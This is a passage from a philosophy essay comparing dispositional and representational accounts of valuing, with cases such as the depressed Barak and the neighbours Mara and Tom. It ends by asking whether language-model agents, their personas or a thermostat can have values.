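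Eventually Barak becomes severely depressed and loses almost all the dispositions of a loving partner. If asked, he would still sincerely say that he values the partnership. A surface theorist will conclude that he no longer values it, but a layer theorist can say that he does and treat his sincere statement as sufficient evidence. Many philosophers accept a similar principle about belief, that when someone sincerely says "I believe it", we have enough reason to think they do.

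Barak's statement is weaker evidence than this suggests, because he may be relying on memories of happier years or on a picture of himself as a loyal man. If the layer theorist has in mind a belief that the partnership is valuable, his statement is good evidence for it, but such a belief may not be enough for valuing. The reader who judges the Icelandic sagas to be great literature but never cares about them has a similar belief, and the depressed Barak looks rather like that reader. If the layer theorist means a desire, that would be closer to valuing. But if the desire no longer moves Barak or affects his feelings, we have little besides his word as evidence that he has it.

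### Is the depression a mask?

A surface theorist might instead say that Barak still has his dispositions but that the depression masks them. If a drug lifted the depression and all his old concern for Abby came back, it would seem odd to say that he had stopped valuing the partnership and then started again.

Jahn and Beck's answer relies on the simple conditional analysis, which does not allow for masked dispositions. On that analysis, the depressed Barak may have a disposition to consider Abby's needs *when he is not depressed*, but he lacks the plain disposition to consider her needs. They take the plain disposition to be essential to valuing, but admit that other surface theorists could choose differently. They add that the example doesn't depend on illness, since Barak could have been worn down by life until he had few dispositions left.

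This answer is more a choice about how to define the surface-account than an argument against masks, and Schwitzgebel does not make the same choice. In *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (2022), a blog post about belief, he notes that dispositionalists usually take the relevant dispositions to hold only when other things are equal. A philosopher who applied this to valuing could excuse Barak during a winter of depression. Ten years of it would be harder to excuse, because by then depression would be more his normal state than an interruption.

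To distinguish a masked disposition from a lost one, we need to know what remains in Barak while he is ill. In the wrapped glass, the molecular structure remains. Johansen (2025) proposes that to have a disposition is to exert a certain kind of influence, even if something else in the same object prevents the response. By that standard, Barak is still disposed to help Abby only if something in him still pushes him towards helping her, however weakly. If nothing does, and the drug would make him devoted to whoever was nearby, then he has lost the disposition and the drug would give him a new one.

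So anyone who defends the masking reply has to appeal to something in Barak that isn't outwardly apparent. But that doesn't commit them to the layer-account, because whatever remains in Barak need not represent anything. The structure of a glass, for example, makes it fragile without representing breaking.

One could also require both the representation and the dispositions. Jahn and Beck see no advantage in this, because it would imply that Barak does not value the partnership when he is depressed, and one reason for accepting the layer-account was to be able to say that he does. Philosophers who want to explain behaviour with representations might still find the combination attractive.

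### What a list of dispositions leaves unexplained

Mara's profile includes dispositions to give to the trust, grieve for the oaks and notice the wood's name in the local paper. The profile doesn't explain why the same person has all of these dispositions. A layer theorist can say that one state concerning the wood affects her decisions, emotions and attention.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, develop this objection for belief, on the working assumption that a theory of belief will fit with theories of other attitudes. They start with causation. A fragile glass doesn't break until something hits it. Likewise, a disposition to give will not produce a cheque until a mental event triggers it, such as the activation of a representation. A dispositionalist may answer that the disposition's causal basis produces the behaviour. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that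 if this basis is neural, there is no prospect of finding a kind of brain state that corresponds to each belief. If it is psychological, the obvious candidates are representations, so the dispositionalist is relying on the rival theory.

Defenders of this view accept that dispositions explain something. Knowing that a man is conscientious helps us predict that he won't leave dirty dishes in the sink. But his conscientiousness is not one of the parts of his mind that interact to make him wash up.

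Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum draw some of their evidence from experiments, including card-sorting work that Jerome Bruner and colleagues published in 1956. People sorted much faster and made fewer mistakes when told to make a pile of spades and clubs than when told to make a pile of non-diamonds and non-hearts, although the two piles contain the same cards. On their account, the difference comes from how people represent the task. With the second instruction, a person who sees a spade must first translate "spade" into "not a diamond and not a heart". A dispositionalist can say that one group is disposed to sort quickly and the other slowly, but that restates the result without explaining it.

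Research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having beliefs that clash, comes closer to valuing. In 1959 Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had people do a pointless task, turning knobs, and then paid them either $20 or $1 to tell others that it was fun. Those paid $1 later said they had liked the task more than those paid $20 did. According to Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, $20 was a good reason to lie but $1 was not, so people who believed they were good felt uncomfortable at having lied for almost nothing. They got rid of the discomfort by coming to believe that the task really had been fun.

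In another type of experiment, people rank items such as record albums, then choose between two they ranked next to each other. When they rank the items again, the one they chose has moved up and the other has moved down. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum report that the change is considerably larger in people with amnesia, who can't remember their first ranking. Liking an album is very different from valuing a wood for its own sake. But if people's favourable attitudes change through a process they don't notice, a list of what everyone knows about valuing will leave that process out.

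Representations would also explain how Mara can seem to value and not value the same thing. Suppose the council's papers call the wood "Plot 19", and Mara, who doesn't know this, signs a petition to sell Plot 19. A profile theorist can record that she responds differently to the two names, and a representationalist can add that she has two representations of one place and connects only one with the oaks.

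All this is good evidence that representations help to produce what people do and feel, but weaker evidence that a value *is* a representation. The card sorters followed an instruction for a few minutes, whereas Mara's concern for the wood has lasted for years and affects much of her life. A surface theorist can accept that representations cause her dispositions and still say that her valuing is the resulting pattern of dispositions. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum disagree, because they think an attitude is whatever our best explanations of its main features refer to. If those explanations refer to representations, the attitude consists in having them.

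### The trouble with counting representations

Schwitzgebel doubts that the explanation is as good as it looks. In *A Dispositionalist Approach to Desire and Valuing* he contrasts his view with two representational accounts, one that treats valuing as having a stored representation of "X is good" and one that treats it as having a representation in a mental "desire box". His detailed objections to this kind of account concern belief, and he begins by asking which representations a person stores.

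*Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* (2025) describes Cynthia, who believes that there are a few beers in her fridge. She also believes that there are fewer than 100, fewer than 101, and so on without end, and she can't be storing each of these beliefs separately. Even without the endless numbers, she has too many beliefs to store this way. If her beliefs about the beer can vary in nine respects, such as brand, price and location, with ten possibilities for each, there are a billion combinations.

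The usual answer is that Cynthia stores a few core beliefs and can quickly derive the rest. Schwitzgebel objects that people can quickly derive many things they don't yet believe. A number is divisible by 3 only if the sum of its digits is. Anyone who knows this can quickly work out that 112 is not divisible by 3, because 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, but few people believe it before doing the sum. He also sees no good way to discover whether Cynthia stores "there's beer in the fridge" and derives "there's Lucky Lager in the fridge", does the reverse, or stores both.

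Mara, too, might store "this wood is valuable", "old oaks are valuable", "nobody should build on the last old wood in the county", or all three. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, raises a related problem about causes. If actions come from particular stored representations, there should be a fact about which one made Mara write this spring's cheque. It is hard to believe that exactly one did, and that anyone who mentioned another would be wrong.

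Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think experiments can answer the question about storage. Other things being equal, retrieving a stored belief takes less time than inferring a new one, so a person who stores "there are eight planets" should agree with that sentence faster than with "there are fewer than 127 planets". Schwitzgebel replies that response times also depend on how long the words take to understand and on much else. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum accept that other things are often not equal. For instance, remembering an old password can take longer than working out whether the universe contains more atoms than there have been presidents called Bush.

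Experimenters could reduce this problem by matching sentences for length and familiarity. Values would pose a further difficulty, since Mara might hesitate over "old oaks are valuable" because the question is new to her or because she has started to wonder about diseased oaks.

Representationalists can also offer an explanation of splintered cases, such as the woman who plans her week around her old father's visits and is irritable as soon as he arrives. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that people store beliefs in separate fragments, which may contradict each other. Lewis, for example, described having believed that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that a nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. The woman might likewise have one representation of her father as precious, which she uses when she plans and talks, and another of him as a burden, which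 controls her reaction when he arrives. Schwitzgebel would only describe her mixed dispositions, while this account explains them. But we have little reason to prefer it until there is evidence for the two representations apart from the behaviour they are supposed to explain.

Representationalists could make fewer commitments by taking "storage" less literally. They might say that a complex process spread over much of Mara's brain counts as storing "the wood is valuable". In *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism*, Schwitzgebel poses a dilemma for this kind of proposal. If any process that gives a person the right dispositions counts as storing the representation, the representationalist is really a dispositionalist using misleading language. If only certain processes count, the theory makes a definite claim about the mind, but that claim is more likely to be false.

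### Values without a single stored item

Some theories fall between these options, locating values inside the mind without identifying each value with one stored item. Aronowitz, in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, starts from the simple idea that people make decisions using explicit representations of value, and that these representations are their values. Research on reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from reward, suggests two kinds of representation. One estimates how much reward to expect from an action, and the other represents how rewarding an outcome is in itself. For Mara, the first would apply to writing a cheque and the second to the wood's survival. Aronowitz argues that identifying values with either kind is incomplete, because values can also be found in how a person divides up the possibilities.

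Suppose the new road could go through the wood, past the school, or around both. The first two routes would cost £8 million each and the third £12 million. An engineer who sorts routes only by cost has two options, a cheap one and an expensive one. However he scores them, he can't prefer the school route to the wood route, because he doesn't distinguish them. Mara sorts the same three routes by whether they go through the wood. Her concern for the wood affects how she sorts the routes, before she scores any of them.

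Aronowitz's example is Masha, who left a religious life. Suppose she no longer finds it rewarding to follow its rules, but when she plans a meal or a day off, she still sorts her options into those the rules allow and those they forbid. A list of everything she finds rewarding might not distinguish her from someone who had never been religious, although her old life still shapes her decisions.

But sorting options differs from favouring some of them. Masha might sort them in the old way because she enjoys choosing what the rules forbid, and a timber merchant might sort the routes exactly as Mara does. So how someone sorts options is better evidence of what matters to their decisions than of what they value. Sorting still creates a difficulty for Jahn and Beck's definition of the layer-account, because a way of sorting options is not a state that represents anything as valuable.

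AI alignment researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen made the more radical claim in 2025 that a human value is spread across much of the mind. In Mara's case, it might include her knowledge of oaks, her habit of walking in the wood, her skill at reading planning maps and her friendships with people at the trust. If she forgot everything she knew about oak disease, she would still value the wood, but slightly differently, since she would no longer worry about it on warm, wet days.

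A layer theorist would find this hard to accept. Jahn and Beck don't think that a whole person, or a very large part of one, could plausibly be a mental representation. If Mara's value is spread that widely, no particular state is her valuing the wood. Her valuing could still be more than a pattern of dispositions. Many parts of her mind could jointly cause her to give and grieve, and a theory of how they did so would explain more than a list of her responses.

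### What the concept is for

Schwitzgebel also has a practical reason for preferring dispositions. He thinks an account of belief should tell us, in words that Jahn and Beck quote, "how people will act when it matters". *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* (Schwitzgebel 2017) describes Daniel, a graduate student who sincerely says that low-paid workers deserve as much respect as lawyers and professors. He argues about this with his uncle and tips generously. But he defers to doctors and engineers without thinking, and when he tries to be friendly to a man clearing tables in a diner, he sounds condescending.

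According to Schwitzgebel, the facts about Daniel don't settle whether he believes what he says, so we can choose a definition of belief partly for its effects. Daniel can be satisfied with himself if sincere words are enough, but he has to look at how he treats people if belief also requires living accordingly. This argument applies at least as well to valuing, since people often say that they value something when others complain about how they treat it.

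Jahn and Beck conclude that the dispute about belief depends mainly on what each side wants the concept to do, and less on empirical evidence or conceptual argument. Representationalists want it to be useful in cognitive science, and dispositionalists want it to help people deal with one another and examine themselves. Jahn and Beck expect the same to be true of valuing, and they allow that each account may be correct in its own context. Abby might have a use for both. If she wants to know whether Barak will remember her operation on Thursday, his dispositions matter. If she is deciding whether to wait for him to recover, she also needs to know whether the representation beneath them remains.

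They find an extra difficulty in the case of valuing. Suppose a woman adopts the surface-account because it encourages self-examination. When she applies it to herself, she discovers that she avoids self-examination whenever she can and therefore doesn't value it. She seems to have lost her reason for adopting the account. The difficulty is less serious than it looks, because self-examination may be valuable even if she doesn't value it. She can keep the account for that reason, and perhaps try to change.

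Purposes can't settle the whole dispute, because an account serves a purpose only if what it assumes about the mind is true. Jahn and Beck's example from economics shows this. Behavioural welfare economists know that people's choices are often inconsistent, so they try to recover a purer set of preferences that reflects what people really value. Jahn and Beck argue that most of this work assumes a layer-account. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden object that it presupposes an "inner rational agent" with consistent preferences that the rest of a person's psychology distorts, and that our best psychological theories don't support this picture. If they are right, economists can't measure those preferences, however useful they would be. Jahn and Beck suggest an alternative that fits the surface-account, which is to work out what a person values from all their dispositions together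 and then ask which choices would match.

Evidence could also help with cases like Barak's. Suppose psychologists followed people through depression and found that their concern for a partner usually returned all at once and already reflected what they had learned about the partner while ill. That would suggest that a state concerning the partner had lasted throughout and kept absorbing information, which a representation can do but the structure of a glass cannot. If people had to rebuild their concern slowly through the same kind of shared experience that created it, there would be less reason to think such a state had survived.

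Schwitzgebel accepts that findings about the mind's structure matter. Replying to a comment on his 2022 post, he says that if Mandelbaum's picture of that structure were perfectly correct, his case for defining belief by dispositions would be weaker, though perhaps not destroyed. But a surface theorist and a layer theorist could agree about everything that survives in Barak and still disagree about whether it amounts to valuing Abby while it does nothing for her.

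## How each account tells valuing for its own sake from valuing as a means

Barak loses nearly all the behaviour of someone who values a partnership. Mara and her neighbour Tom raise the opposite difficulty, since they behave alike but value the wood for different reasons. In this version of the case, Tom no longer minds whether his garden is cool, and he protects the wood only because he believes it keeps up the price of his house.

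In an ordinary year, Mara and Tom are indistinguishable by their behavior. Both give to the trust, notice when the local paper mentions the wood, and speak against the road at the council meeting. Tom is miserable when a storm brings down two of the largest oaks, and he thinks this reasonable, given what he paid for his house. He even satisfies the conditional about the flood barrier, which was meant to show that Mara values the wood for its own sake, because a flood barrier wouldn't help the price of his house.

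Stalnaker's formula doesn't separate them either, since it implies that both want the wood to survive.

### Situations that separate them

To tell whether Tom values the wood for its own sake or for his house price, we need cases where the wood could survive without helping the price, or where he could get the money without the wood. Experimenters look for similar cases when they want to distinguish between an AI model's possible aims.

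| Situation | Mara | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| A survey convinces them that the wood has no effect on house prices | Keeps giving, feels much as before, and plans her spring walks | Stops giving, feels foolish about his past donations, and plans a new kitchen to raise the price |
| A developer offers each of them what the wood adds to a house if they drop their objection to the road | Refuses, feels insulted, and plans the next leaflet | Accepts, feels relieved, and plans how to invest the money |
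| Fire destroys the wood and an insurer pays every householder in full | Grieves, and plans to spend the money on replanting | Banks the cheque, soon stops worrying, and plans a holiday |

Any of these responses could mislead us. Mara might take the developer's money because her father needs care, and Tom might refuse it because he hopes for a better offer.

The fire is also a less reliable test than it looks, because it assumes that people accept substitutes for what they value as a means and reject them for what they value for its own sake. Levi Tenen gives counterexamples to both assumptions in *How Final and Non-Final Valuing Differ*. Candace loses a ring that came from her partner's grandmother. She cares about it only for her partner's sake, but she wouldn't accept a substitute, because no other ring would give her partner the same connection with the past. And someone may value hearing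 a song on the radio for its own sake, yet be just as happy to hear it a few minutes later instead.

### The persistence test

Someone who identifies a value with one disposition will want a single conditional to do the work of the whole table. The best candidate generalises the case of the survey:

> If the agent stopped believing that the thing leads to anything else the agent wants, the agent would still want it.

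Mara passes this persistence test and Tom fails it. *Theorizing about desire* (2008), a post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, gives an example of why means tend to fail the test. Someone mistakes a plastic apple for a real one and is tempted to eat it. We could say that they want to eat the plastic apple, or that they want something tasty and believe the apple will provide it. The second description also explains why they lose interest as soon as they discover the mistake.

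Cox (2020), in *Constitutivism about Instrumental Desire and Introspective Belief*, compares two explanations of this pattern. On the first, Tom's desire for a high price and his belief about the wood cause and sustain a further desire that the wood survive. On the second, there is no further desire, and wanting the wood as a means simply consists in having the other two states, suitably related. Michael Smith defends the second view. He argues that a desire for a means vanishes as soon as the belief does, which would be strange if the belief had merely caused the desire long ago. Cox thinks this dismisses the causal view too quickly, because a cause can go on sustaining its effect, but agrees that the second view explains the pattern better. If the desires were separate, a desire for a means should sometimes outlast the states it depends on, and Cox says that nobody has observed this.

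Pruss (2010), in *Instrumental desire*, reaches a similar conclusion from the premise that mental states have inertia. If Tom's desire for the wood were a separate state, it would presumably outlast his belief about prices for a while. He would then want the wood as a means without thinking it was a means to anything. Pruss also argues that if Tom knew that saving the wood was both necessary and sufficient for keeping up the price, a separate desire for the wood would add to his motivation. He would then pursue the wood more strongly than he wants the price, which would be irrational.

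If these arguments work, the one-disposition account has a simple way to tell the neighbours apart. Tom is disposed to keep up the price of his house, not to save the wood as such, and he manifests that disposition by protecting the wood for as long as he thinks it helps the price.

### Habits, forgotten reasons and fast bicycles

Suppose Tom reads the survey, believes it, and still sends the trust his usual cheque next spring because he has done so for twenty years. He is acting for the wood after losing his reason for doing so. Cox says nobody has observed a stray desire of this kind in fully rational people, but Tom's cheque could be a lapse in rationality, or an action without desire. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Happiness, desire and will*, John Stuart Mill insisted that the will is different from desire, and had in mind people whose purposes are fixed.

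A defender of the test can add that a habit of writing cheques isn't a desire that the wood survive, since Tom wouldn't look for another way to help if the trust closed. But habits can be broader than this. If Tom had also got used to checking council papers and finding new ways to block each plan, he would pass the test even if he would be glad to stop and, like the radio man, saw no point in any of it.

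Forgotten reasons are easier to handle. At eighty, Tom no longer remembers his belief about prices, but he still wants the wood to survive and remembers that he had some good reason for this, to do with his own affairs. In a comment on Pruss's post, Heath White distinguishes believing that something is a means to a particular end from believing that it is a means to some unspecified thing one wants. Tom still has the second kind of belief. The test covers his case because it removes the belief that the wood leads to anything else he wants. In reply, Pruss adjusts the inertia argument in the same way.

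Mara values the wood both for its own sake and as a means, since she is glad that it soaks up flood water. She passes the test because she would still have plenty of other reasons to value the wood if she learned that it soaks up nothing. Tenen's example of a cyclist is more difficult. The cyclist values a bike for winning races, but also appreciates it for its own sake because of the sleek design that makes it fast. If the design turned out to slow the bike down, the cyclist might stop valuing it in either way. The test would then wrongly imply that the cyclist had only ever valued the bike as a means. We could instead ask how the cyclist would feel if there were no more races, but we would be choosing that question because we already knew what the cyclist valued.

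The test can also change what it is meant to measure. Once Tom no longer thinks of the wood as an investment, he might look closely at the oaks for the first time and fall in love with them. He would still want the wood, although before the survey he valued it only as a means. The survey would be a fink, like the letter that would make Mara's cousin care.

So persistence is good evidence of valuing something for its own sake, but can't be the definition. A profile theorist can treat it as one conditional among many. Tom keeps giving out of habit but would feel nothing after the fire, so he poorly matches the profile of someone who values the wood for its own sake. The cyclist might fail the persistence test but still match the rest of the profile well, by polishing the bike all winter and hating to see a scratch on it.

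For a representational account, the difference lies in what the inner state represents. Jahn and Beck's definition of the layer-account isn't specific enough to capture this difference, because Tom also represents the wood as valuable, since he thinks it is worth thousands of pounds to him. A layer theorist has to add that Mara's state represents the wood as valuable for its own sake, or say that Tom's "desire box" contains only the price of his house. Either version allows for habit, because the habitual Tom may have no such representation of the wood. But to find out which representation someone has, we would still rely heavily on situations like those in the table.

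### Tenen's answer: the reasons people act on

Tenen wants a distinction that doesn't decide in advance which things people can value for their own sake. This rules out several obvious proposals. Valuing as a means can't be defined as valuing that depends on a belief that the thing is useful, because the cyclist's appreciation of the bike depends on such a belief, as Tom's valuing of the wood does. It also can't be defined as valuing something for a reason that comes from something else one values. People treasure an heirloom because they loved the relative who owned it, and several philosophers think they value it partly for its own sake.

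Emotions don't reliably distinguish the two kinds of valuing either. Gerald Gaus proposed that people value something for its own sake if and only if they have a positive emotional disposition towards it, and value it purely as a means if they judge it an effective or necessary tool. Tenen replies with the example of a car that breaks down just after a repair. The owner's family has another car, so the owner isn't stranded, but still slams the bonnet and is angry with the car itself. The example doesn't quite refute Gaus, because he required a positive emotion. But someone who curses a car when it fails may well feel fond of it when it starts, and Tom could feel the same way about the oaks.

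Tenen concludes that we should look at why people respond as they do. The difference is "conative-volitional", meaning that it concerns what people want and what they adopt as a reason. Roughly:

People value something *for the sake of something else* if they are prone to see reasons to protect it, seek it out and so on because they want it to contribute to something else. They value it *for its own sake* if they are prone to see such reasons, but not always because they want it to contribute to something else.

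A thing can contribute to something else by causing it or by being part of it, as sugar is part of a cake. Tom sees a reason to protect the wood because he wants it to keep his house price up, while Mara sees a reason in the age of the oaks.

Valuing something as a means requires both a want and a reason. Window shoppers may long to use what they see, but if they don't treat that longing as a reason to buy anything, they don't value the goods for the sake of using them. A student who thinks it would be best to study in the library, but is determined to avoid it that evening, doesn't value the library for the sake of the exam.

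The account includes "prone to" because people rarely think about much of what they use. Most fridge owners never consider the wiring, but they would see a reason to fix it if it failed. To decide what someone would see as a reason, Tenen holds fixed their relevant plans and whatever they currently value for its own sake. Applying the same rule to the persistence test would exclude the case in which the survey makes Tom come to love the oaks. But the revised test couldn't define valuing something for its own sake, because we would have to know what Tom values that way before running it.

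A referee objected that people want to spend time with those they love, so perhaps every reason they act on involves wanting the beloved to contribute to something, such as an evening together. Tenen answers that we can ask why they want the evening. They value the beloved as a means if the only answer is that the evening will make them happy, but for the beloved's own sake if they want it simply because of who the beloved is.

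This account handles the hard cases better than the persistence test does. The Tom who sends his cheque out of habit sees no reason to send it, and the cyclist sees the bike's fine engineering as a reason to look after it, apart from any race. But the account applies only to creatures that can take something as a reason, and Tenen thinks that animals and very young children have at most an early form of valuing things for the sake of something else. People can also be wrong about their reasons. Tom might sincerely say that he fights for the oaks because they are old, and then take the developer's money. The account misclassifies him if his reason is whatever he tells himself, and if his reason is whatever actually guides him, we need conditionals like those in the table to identify it.

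### Valuing a whole for its parts

People can also value something for its own sake only because of its connection with other things they value. In an example from Perrine's *Towards an Account of Basic Final Value* (2023), many people think visiting relatives is good for its own sake, but if it is, that is because of the particular exchanges during the visit. Perrine calls this non-basic final value. By contrast, if George's enjoyment of a beer after work is good for its own sake, that isn't because of its connection with anything else good, so its final value is basic. These claims are about value, but Perrine, like Brentano, ties value to fitting attitudes.

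Suppose Mara values her Sundays in the wood for the hour she spends among the oldest oaks. If those oaks were fenced off, she would lose interest in the rest of the day. That doesn't make the Sunday a means, because the hour is part of the day rather than an effect of it. So the persistence test should remove only her beliefs about what the Sunday leads to.

The distinction also matters to anyone who tries to add up what Mara values. Suppose the fact that the oldest oak is standing is worth 10 to her, and the facts that the gate is green and that the bench is dry are worth nothing. The combination of these three facts has six smaller parts: each fact alone and each pair. Three of those parts include the oak and are worth 10 each, so adding up all six gives 30. Counting only the part with basic value gives 10, because the oak is then counted once.

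According to Perrine, people favour something for its own sake only if the conditions under which they come to favour it include considering it in abstraction, which means without considering its effects or any larger situation it belongs to. Mara is glad at the thought of the oaks standing even when she thinks of nothing else, while Tom has no opinion if we ask him to leave house prices out of it. On this account, Mara can value the wood both for its own sake and for soaking up flood water. She couldn't do so on another suggestion, that something favoured for its own sake is the last item in a chain of purposes, favoured for the sake of nothing further.

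This test doesn't require anyone to change their beliefs, so it is less likely to create the attitude it is meant to detect. It also lets Mara think about the parts of her Sunday. Smith's later account of desire has a similar condition, about being pleased by what a thing is like in itself. That condition is too narrow if Mara loves the wood partly because it is the last of its kind in the county. On Perrine's proposal, she can consider the fact that the last old wood in the county is standing.

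The proposal is limited as a theory of valuing because it gives only a necessary condition. It also sorts favourable attitudes into kinds without explaining what they are, so it leaves open whether such an attitude is a disposition to act, a functional profile or a representation. And it excludes animals that can't consider things in abstraction, as Perrine accepts for a pet cat, Mala.

### When a means becomes an end

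Suppose Tom joins the trust's monthly work parties to protect his investment and keeps going for twenty years. By the end, he would turn down the developer's money and grieve if the wood burned.

Bostrom (2022), in *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics*, uses "intrinsification" to mean eventually coming to value for its own sake something that started as a reliable enough proxy for later reward. His main example is morality. People learn to predict what will make others angry and avoid doing it, and later they follow the same norms even when they have no immediate incentive to. He thinks other values can form this way too. The idea is much older. The psychologist Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, held that adult motives become independent of the earlier motives they grew out of. Mill thought that whatever people desire for itself they desire as a part of their happiness, and that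 they don't desire it for itself until it has become such a part.

The philosopher Agnes Callard is more interested in values that people work to acquire. On the podcast Minds Almost Meeting, she sets aside cases in which forces simply act on someone and leave them with a new value, and says she is a little sceptical that this can happen. Tom's case falls somewhere in between, because he chose to go to the work parties but didn't go in order to come to love the oaks.

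On a one-disposition account that uses the persistence test, the wood stops being only a means for Tom when the test's conditional becomes true of him. Even Tom might not notice the change for years, because he still believes that the wood raises the price of his house and acts accordingly.

An earlier sign might exist if Pruss is right that a separate desire adds to motivation. Suppose Tom is sure that the wood adds £5,000 to the value of his house. As an investor, he would pay up to £5,000 to save it. If after ten years he would pay £7,000, something else must account for the extra £2,000. It could be a new concern for the wood or the company of the other volunteers.

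On a representational account, there may be no definite moment when a new representation forms, because some inner states build up gradually. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, revises the theory that to desire something is for the brain's reward-learning system to treat it as a reward when it arrives. On the revised theory, to desire something is for that system to expect it to be rewarding. Suppose Tom's expectation about the wood itself, apart from any money, starts at 0 and each visit closes a tenth of the gap between it and 1. It reaches 0.47 after six visits and 0.52 after seven. If we say he desires the wood for its own sake from 0.5 upwards, the change comes on the seventh visit, even though nothing special happened on that visit.

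A profile theorist expects Tom to come to value the wood for its own sake gradually, with no single moment when he starts. He might grieve for fallen oaks years before he would turn down the developer, and for much of that time the best answer is that he kind of values the wood for its own sake.

On Tenen's account, Tom may start to value the oaks for their own sake early, since he only has to become prone to see some reason to protect them that doesn't depend on wanting them to contribute to something else. He can keep his old reason too.

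If the survey arrives after Tom has changed, he will go on giving, but he would do the same from habit, so his giving doesn't show whether he values the wood for its own sake. He does if he would look for another way to help if the trust closed, would grieve over the fire, and would hate to stop caring rather than be glad to lose the urge to give. This is true even though he first joined the trust for the money.

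## Whether AI systems can have values on each account

Tom needed years of work parties before he valued the wood for its own sake. Suppose the trust sets up an AI agent to defend it. The software keeps a file that begins "You want the old oak wood to survive". Every morning it sends the file, with any new council papers, to a large language model, a neural network trained on a huge amount of text to predict what comes next. The model writes a plan, and the software carries it out by filing objections, emailing volunteers and adding notes to the file. Does any part of this system, or the system as a whole, value the wood?

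### The model, the character and the agent

One candidate for the thing that has values is the trained model, whose settings normally stay fixed once training ends. One user may ask it to argue for keeping a wood, while a road builder asks the same model for leaflets in favour of building a road there. The model is disposed to argue for either side, depending on the prompt, so it seems to value neither outcome. At most, it might value something that both tasks serve, such as pleasing the user.

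Another candidate is the character that the model presents. According to Shanahan (2025), models can take on an endless variety of personas with suitable prompting. One could be a passionate lover of oaks. But an actor playing Mara would also say everything she says, and we wouldn't conclude that the actor values the wood.

The third candidate is the whole agent, made up of the model, the file and the software that connects them. It could keep defending the wood for years, even if the trust replaced the model with a newer one. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers prefers a candidate between the character and the agent. He argues that people who chat with a language model are talking to a virtual entity tied to the memory of that conversation, and that this entity has "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires".

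The answer can differ between a model and the chatbot that a company builds on it. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein tend to ask about the model's inner representations and the chatbot's dispositions to act.

### A party in Smallville

An agent built around a language model is the strongest candidate on the one-disposition account. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that, on most theories of belief and desire, such agents have both. Their main examples come from Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues created in 2023. Each agent starts with a short description of its job, relationships and goals. It records what it observes as English sentences in a "memory stream". A language model then scores the memories for importance, draws general conclusions from them and plans the next day.

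One language agent's description gave it the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers in the plan. In Stalnaker's terms, the agent was disposed to act in ways that would tend to produce a successful party if its beliefs were true. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that its beliefs are plain statements in the memory stream and its desires are sentences beginning "You desire that". They call theories like Stalnaker's "narrow dispositionalism" because these theories leave out dispositions to have conscious experiences, though they may include dispositions to think as well as to act. They conclude that every viable narrow theory implies that language agents have beliefs and desires.

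By the same reasoning, the trust's agent wants the wood to survive. We can conclude that it values the wood's survival only if we assume that valuing something is simply wanting it, and the example of the man who turns on radios is a strong reason to doubt that.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini face a similar problem when they ask whether satisfying an agent's desires would make its life go better. Chris Heathwood holds that only desires in which a person is genuinely attracted to something, and not merely disposed to get it, matter in this way. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that an AI agent might count as genuinely attracted to an action when its disposition comes from reasoning about how to achieve its basic goals. This excludes rote habits, such as Tom's yearly cheque after he stops caring about house prices. It may not exclude the radio man, who works out which rooms have radios in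 them and goes there, and so seems to reason towards an aim as well as any language agent does.

### The thermostat

If we read Stalnaker's formula loosely enough, a thermostat satisfies it. When the dial is set to 20°C and the room is at 17°C, a metal strip bends, closes a circuit and turns on the heating. If we treat the bent strip as a belief that the room is too cold, the thermostat is disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring the room to 20°C if its belief were true. On that reading, it can also have false beliefs. If someone holds a candle under the strip in a freezing room, the thermostat wrongly believes the room is warm and leaves the heating off. The thermostat also has no further goal that a warm room serves. So if valuing is wanting, and wanting is this disposition, the thermostat values a room at 20°C for its own sake.

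Hardly anyone would accept this, so a defender of the one-disposition account has to add a stricter condition. In *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, Kasirzadeh and McGeer distinguish the strength of a disposition from its robustness. A dog that nearly always sits when its master tells it to, but ignores everyone else, has a strong disposition that isn't very robust, because it shows in only a narrow range of conditions. The thermostat's disposition is similarly narrow. If the boiler breaks, the thermostat keeps closing the same circuit and does nothing else to keep the room warm, such as shutting a window. The trust's agent, by contrast, would organise a petition if its objection failed. We could therefore say that wanting something requires a disposition to find new means to it in a wide range of situations.

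That means Mara and the thermostat differ only in degree. The philosopher Kadri Vihvelin accepts this, holding that the human ability to choose for reasons differs from a thermostat's capacities only in complexity. Kasirzadeh and McGeer side with Ryle, who thought there was a difference in kind. They argue that people acquire abilities such as playing chess by practising and responding to feedback, whereas a vase is fragile without any practice. On their view, AI systems that learn from reward can have such abilities, but systems that only follow logical rules cannot.

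Requiring practice would exclude the thermostat, because its maker built in its disposition. But Kasirzadeh and McGeer grant that an exact physical copy of a skilled creature would have the same skills without having practised. They think the example is misleading, because real skills fade without use. Even so, a copy of Mara made this morning would presumably care about the wood, so it is doubtful that valuing requires a history of practice.

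### When a value is a good explanation

Interpretationists hold that a system has whatever beliefs and desires best explain its behaviour. They exclude the thermostat because we gain nothing by describing it as wanting a warm room. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, judge such explanations by how accurately they predict behaviour, how wide a range of circumstances they cover, and how easy they are to use.

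They illustrate this with an apple and a cup of coffee. "The apple fell because it wanted to reach the ground" is easy to use but doesn't help us predict when the apple will want to fall, and gravity gives much better predictions. "She bought coffee because she wanted some" lets us predict that she won't want more after several cups and may want some again tomorrow. Atomic physics would be more accurate, but nobody could use it to predict when a friend will want coffee.

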